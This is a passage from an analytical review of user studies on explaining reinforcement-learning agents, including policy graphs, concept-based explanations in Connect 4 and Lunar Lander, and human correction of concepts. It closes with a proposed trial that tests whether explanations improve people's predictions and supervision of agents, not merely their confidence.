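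The workers without a graph did far worse than chance. Only one in 33 chose correctly, while random guesses among the car's three possible actions would have been right about a third of the time. Most workers probably expected the car to drive straight towards the flag. Liu and colleagues chose Mountain Car because the agent's behaviour is counterintuitive, so a graph may help less in games where people's first guess is usually right.

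Neither of the other graphs had verbal labels, so the comparison partly tests whether labels help people find the right node. That can't fully explain the advantage of CAPS, because its users also did much better on the second question, when everyone knew the right node. A short description of the car's strategy in plain words would have been a stronger baseline.

The graph already contained the answer, so the test also measured how well people read the graph. If a graph is inaccurate, people can read it perfectly and still predict the agent's behavior badly.

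In a second study, students at Wake Forest University asked "what if" questions about the agent and saw how a change would affect the task's length and the chance of failure. According to the abstract, 68.2% became more confident in their understanding. In the detailed tables, confidence rose for 21 of 44 people (47.7%) in Mountain Car and 15 of 51 (29.4%) in a simple grid world. In each game, nearly a fifth became less confident.

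Many of these students had started at the top of the scale. Of those who could have moved up, 75% did in each game. But the study had no comparison group, and people who start near the bottom of a scale have more room to rise than to fall. In addition, the first confidence question was about the environment, while the last was about the agent's behaviour.

Students who gained confidence in Mountain Car were right 95% of the time when asked how long the task would take, compared with 60% for those whose confidence stayed the same. The students answered that question before using the "what if" tool, so the tool can't have caused the difference.

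### Concepts that teach people to play

Das and colleagues measured whether people got better at a game. Their system, State2Explanation, uses concepts that meet their strict definition, which requires each one to be relevant to the goal. In Connect 4, where players drop tokens into columns and try to get four in a row, the concepts include controlling the centre, making three in a row and blocking an opponent's win. Programmed rules detect the concepts, and templates turn them into sentences such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance."

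The system learns to match moves with explanations by placing both in a shared space. One network turns the positions before and after a move into a vector s, and another turns an explanation into a vector e. Training minimises

L = average of (‖s − e‖ − y)²,

where ‖s − e‖ is the distance between the vectors, and y is 0 if the explanation fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. Matching pairs therefore end up close together, and mismatched pairs end up about 1 apart. For a new move, the system retrieves the nearest explanation. It was right about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and nearly always in Lunar Lander.

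One use of the explanations is to decide when the agent gets extra rewards during training. In Connect 4, a winning move earns 10 points, a block earns 5, and playing in the center or making an open three in a row earns 1. With these rewards, the agent needed about 200,000 fewer training steps to reach a similar win rate. In Lunar Lander, it learned about as fast as an agent trained with the game's existing expert-written reward, which is unsurprising because the concepts came from that reward.

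After training, people see the explanations while they watch the agent play. The explanations are based on human rules for what makes a move good, and the system doesn't examine the agent's network to produce them, so people can learn good strategy from them without learning why the agent chose a move. The extra rewards make it more plausible that the agent learned to value the same things, but they don't prove it.

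Participants played three scored games, watched the expert agent with one kind of explanation, and played three more. The Connect 4 study had 75 people and the Lunar Lander study had 105, with 15 in each group. The table shows the average change in their scores.

| What participants saw with the agent's moves | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.039 | −0.051 |
| The action | −0.041 | −0.049 |
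| The action and its estimated value | −0.104 | −0.067 |
| Concepts assigned by the rules | +0.256 | not tested |
| Concepts retrieved by the system | +0.215 | −0.043 |
| Retrieved concepts, filtered | not tested | +0.034 |
| Retrieved concepts, grouped over time | not tested | +0.100 |
| Retrieved concepts, filtered and grouped | not tested | +0.156 |

In Connect 4, people improved significantly more with retrieved concepts than with no explanation. But the score used the same point values as the agent's extra rewards, so someone who had just read about central play gained points by moving to the centre, even if they went on to lose. The rewarded strategies are sensible, so the improvement may be real, but counting wins would be a fairer test.

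Ordinary concept explanations barely helped people in the Lunar Lander study, probably because they were repetitive. For example, "decreases lander speed" applied at nearly every step. Filtering removed concepts that were not urgent, and grouping replaced repeated messages with a single instruction for several steps. Only filtering and grouping together were significantly better than no explanation. With 15 people per condition, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit from grouping alone.

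Participants in every group tended to agree that they had improved, including those who saw no explanations and whose scores fell slightly. Measuring only their opinions would therefore have made every condition look effective.

### When people misjudge their understanding

Towers and colleagues found the same problem when they asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal. They trained agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with one of four goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life quickly. People saw an explanation of one agent's behaviour and chose its goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The study tested four kinds of explanation, none of which used a knowledge graph or named concepts.

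| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but they were right only about half as often with the sentence as with the video. The reward forecast had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest rating. Its accuracy advantage came mainly from the agent that tried to lose a life, because only that agent had negative rewards.

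People's confidence was a guide to their accuracy for some explanations. With the video, accuracy rose from 31% when people felt unconfident to 60% when they felt very confident. With the sentence about the next action, very confident answers were right only 21% of the time. Researchers therefore need to check, for each kind of explanation, whether more confident answers are more accurate.

People may also fail to notice when an explanation helps them. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) studies graphs for teams of agents. In the largest settings, policy graphs adapted from CAPS had 265 to 1,274 nodes, while the paper's alternative, a diagram showing which tasks must come before others, had 7 to 20. This is partly because each diagram covers one episode, while the policy graphs cover 100.

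Twenty people used both kinds of summary to answer questions about which agents did which tasks and in what order. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the compact diagrams and 3.1 with the policy graphs. They knew their scores before rating the summaries, but they rated the diagrams significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. The researchers suggest that people liked the familiar flowchart layout of the policy graphs.

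Satisfaction was similarly uninformative in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), where people gave feedback to an agent and then saw examples of how its behaviour had changed. Average satisfaction was similar whether the examples used the board on which people had given feedback, a board with a salient contrast, or a random board. People felt that the feedback board best showed the effect of their feedback. But those who saw salient contrasts were most willing to let the agent act for them, and their final agents scored highest. That was also the only group in which people who delegated had significantly better agents than people who did not.

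Explanations sometimes improve both people's performance and their ratings. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people tried to work out why an agent had failed to make coffee in a game. Everyone saw a video and four still images. A randomly chosen group also saw generated images of how the surroundings would have had to look for the agent to act correctly. This group found the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the others. Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. The group with the extra images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort.

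The higher trust is harder to see as a benefit, because the agent had performed badly in every scenario. People could reasonably trust the error reports more, but not the agent itself. The explanations helped least when the researchers had removed an object that the agent did not need for the task. In that case, 27% of people with explanations found the cause, compared with 3% without them. Explanations are most needed in such cases, because an agent's dependence on something irrelevant is hard to guess from the task.

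*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct test of prediction. Participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation, marked any errors they noticed in it, and predicted again. They were significantly more accurate with the researchers' explanations than with none or with two simpler kinds. The odds of a correct answer were between 4 and 18 times higher, depending on the comparison. The researchers' explanations did not differ significantly from ones that people had written, though this doesn't prove that the two were equally good.

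### When people correct the concepts

In earlier tests of concept bottlenecks, programs with access to the true concept values made the corrections. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had people make them instead. They recruited 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions and 104 others to play blackjack. In both tasks, a network with a concept bottleneck gave advice, and some participants could change its concept values with sliders. The networks were classifiers, not reinforcement-learning agents, but checking and correcting concepts is similar work.

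Only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had the sliders used them to make any corrections. These players agreed with the network more often when they had corrected it (87% of moves, compared with 77% otherwise), but their own moves were not significantly more accurate. Simply showing the concepts significantly improved accuracy compared with showing no explanation. For example, it rose from 84.6% to 91.0% for players advised by the more accurate network.

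The dermatology participants, by contrast, agreed with the network 82% of the time when they left its concepts alone, and with its first answer 66% of the time when they corrected them. The network was right on about 70% of the images. Furby and colleagues interpret the 82% as too much trust and the 66% as better calibrated. However, people could agree with the network 70% of the time and still accept wrong answers and reject right ones. They may also make corrections mainly when the answer already looks doubtful, which would lower agreement even if the sliders had no effect.

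Corrections often made the concept values more accurate without improving the network's answers. People changed only two or three concepts at a time, whereas the robots in the game of tag recovered when a program corrected all five kinds of concept. A network may also give little weight to the concepts people consider important. Correcting a graph memory could have larger consequences, because a stored fact can affect many later actions. If someone wrongly changes the signal's colour at the start of the corridor, the mistake won't be visible until the agent reaches the fork.

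### Does preference matter anyway?

Preference is worth measuring because people may not read explanations they dislike. Zhang and colleagues report that participants in a small expert study found the team's causal graphs useful for inspecting high-level strategies in a war game. This is some evidence that such people would try the tool, but not that it would help them predict the agent's behavior better.

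A misleading explanation does more harm when it is popular, because more people will act on it. It makes more sense to test accuracy first and use preference to choose among explanations that work equally well. If the designers of the team diagrams had relied on ratings alone, they would have had little reason to replace the policy graphs, even though those graphs led to more mistakes.

### A trial that could settle the question

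A decisive trial could use corridor agents connected to only one memory, as in the test of faithfulness proposed earlier. Researchers would randomly assign people to see one of the following:

- recordings of the agent;
- recordings and the graph the agent actually uses;
- recordings and the same facts in plain sentences;
- recordings and a convincing but false graph, taken from a different agent.

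Participants would then predict the agent's turns in new episodes and state their confidence in each prediction. Some episodes would include a false memory or an unfamiliar signal. The explanations would not include the next action, so participants couldn't look up the answer. Next, participants would supervise the agent and decide when to correct a fact or take control, and the researchers would measure the reward earned. Participants would say which explanation they preferred only at the end.

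*ReShap* (2026) already separates two of these measures. In one task of its study design, people work out an agent's action from a readable policy. In another, they watch game clips and then rate their trust.

The groups would have to be much larger than 15. A trial with one prediction per person would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct predictions from 60% to 70%. Asking each person for more predictions would reduce that number, but doubling the predictions would not halve it, because one person's answers tend to be alike.

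If the true graph improved predictions and supervision but the false one did not, people would be learning something real about the agent. If both graphs raised confidence equally, researchers should stop treating confidence as evidence of understanding. If plain sentences worked as well as the true graph, the benefit would come from the facts, and the graph format would add little.
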